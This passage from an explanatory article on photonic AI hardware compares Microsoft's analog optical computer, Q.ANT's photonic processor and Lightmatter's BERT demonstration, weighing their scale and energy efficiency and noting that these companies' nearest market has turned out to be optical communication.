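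Microsoft's analog optical computer, which its researchers described in *Nature* in September 2025, avoids many of the conversions. Signals loop between optical parts and analogue electronics, and the machine converts only the final result to digital form. The optics held 256 weights at a time, and by reusing the optics the team ran models with up to 4,096 weights, which could classify small images. The Llama model on Nova has 17 million times as many weights. Microsoft projects 500 trillion operations a second per watt, but for a much larger machine.

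The German company Q.ANT demonstrated a newer photonic processor in Chicago in November 2026. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, it used light to compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different frequencies, inside a language model. Lumai uses light for a different calculation, so success with one method is weak evidence about the other.

The American company Lightmatter has run established AI models, including the language model BERT, on a photonic processor with close to normal accuracy. The processor did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, making it less efficient than the H100. In *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), Lightmatter presented this work as research for the future and said it was "fully committed" to connecting chips instead. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that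 companies across the industry that set out to compute with light have also found their nearest market in using it for communication.
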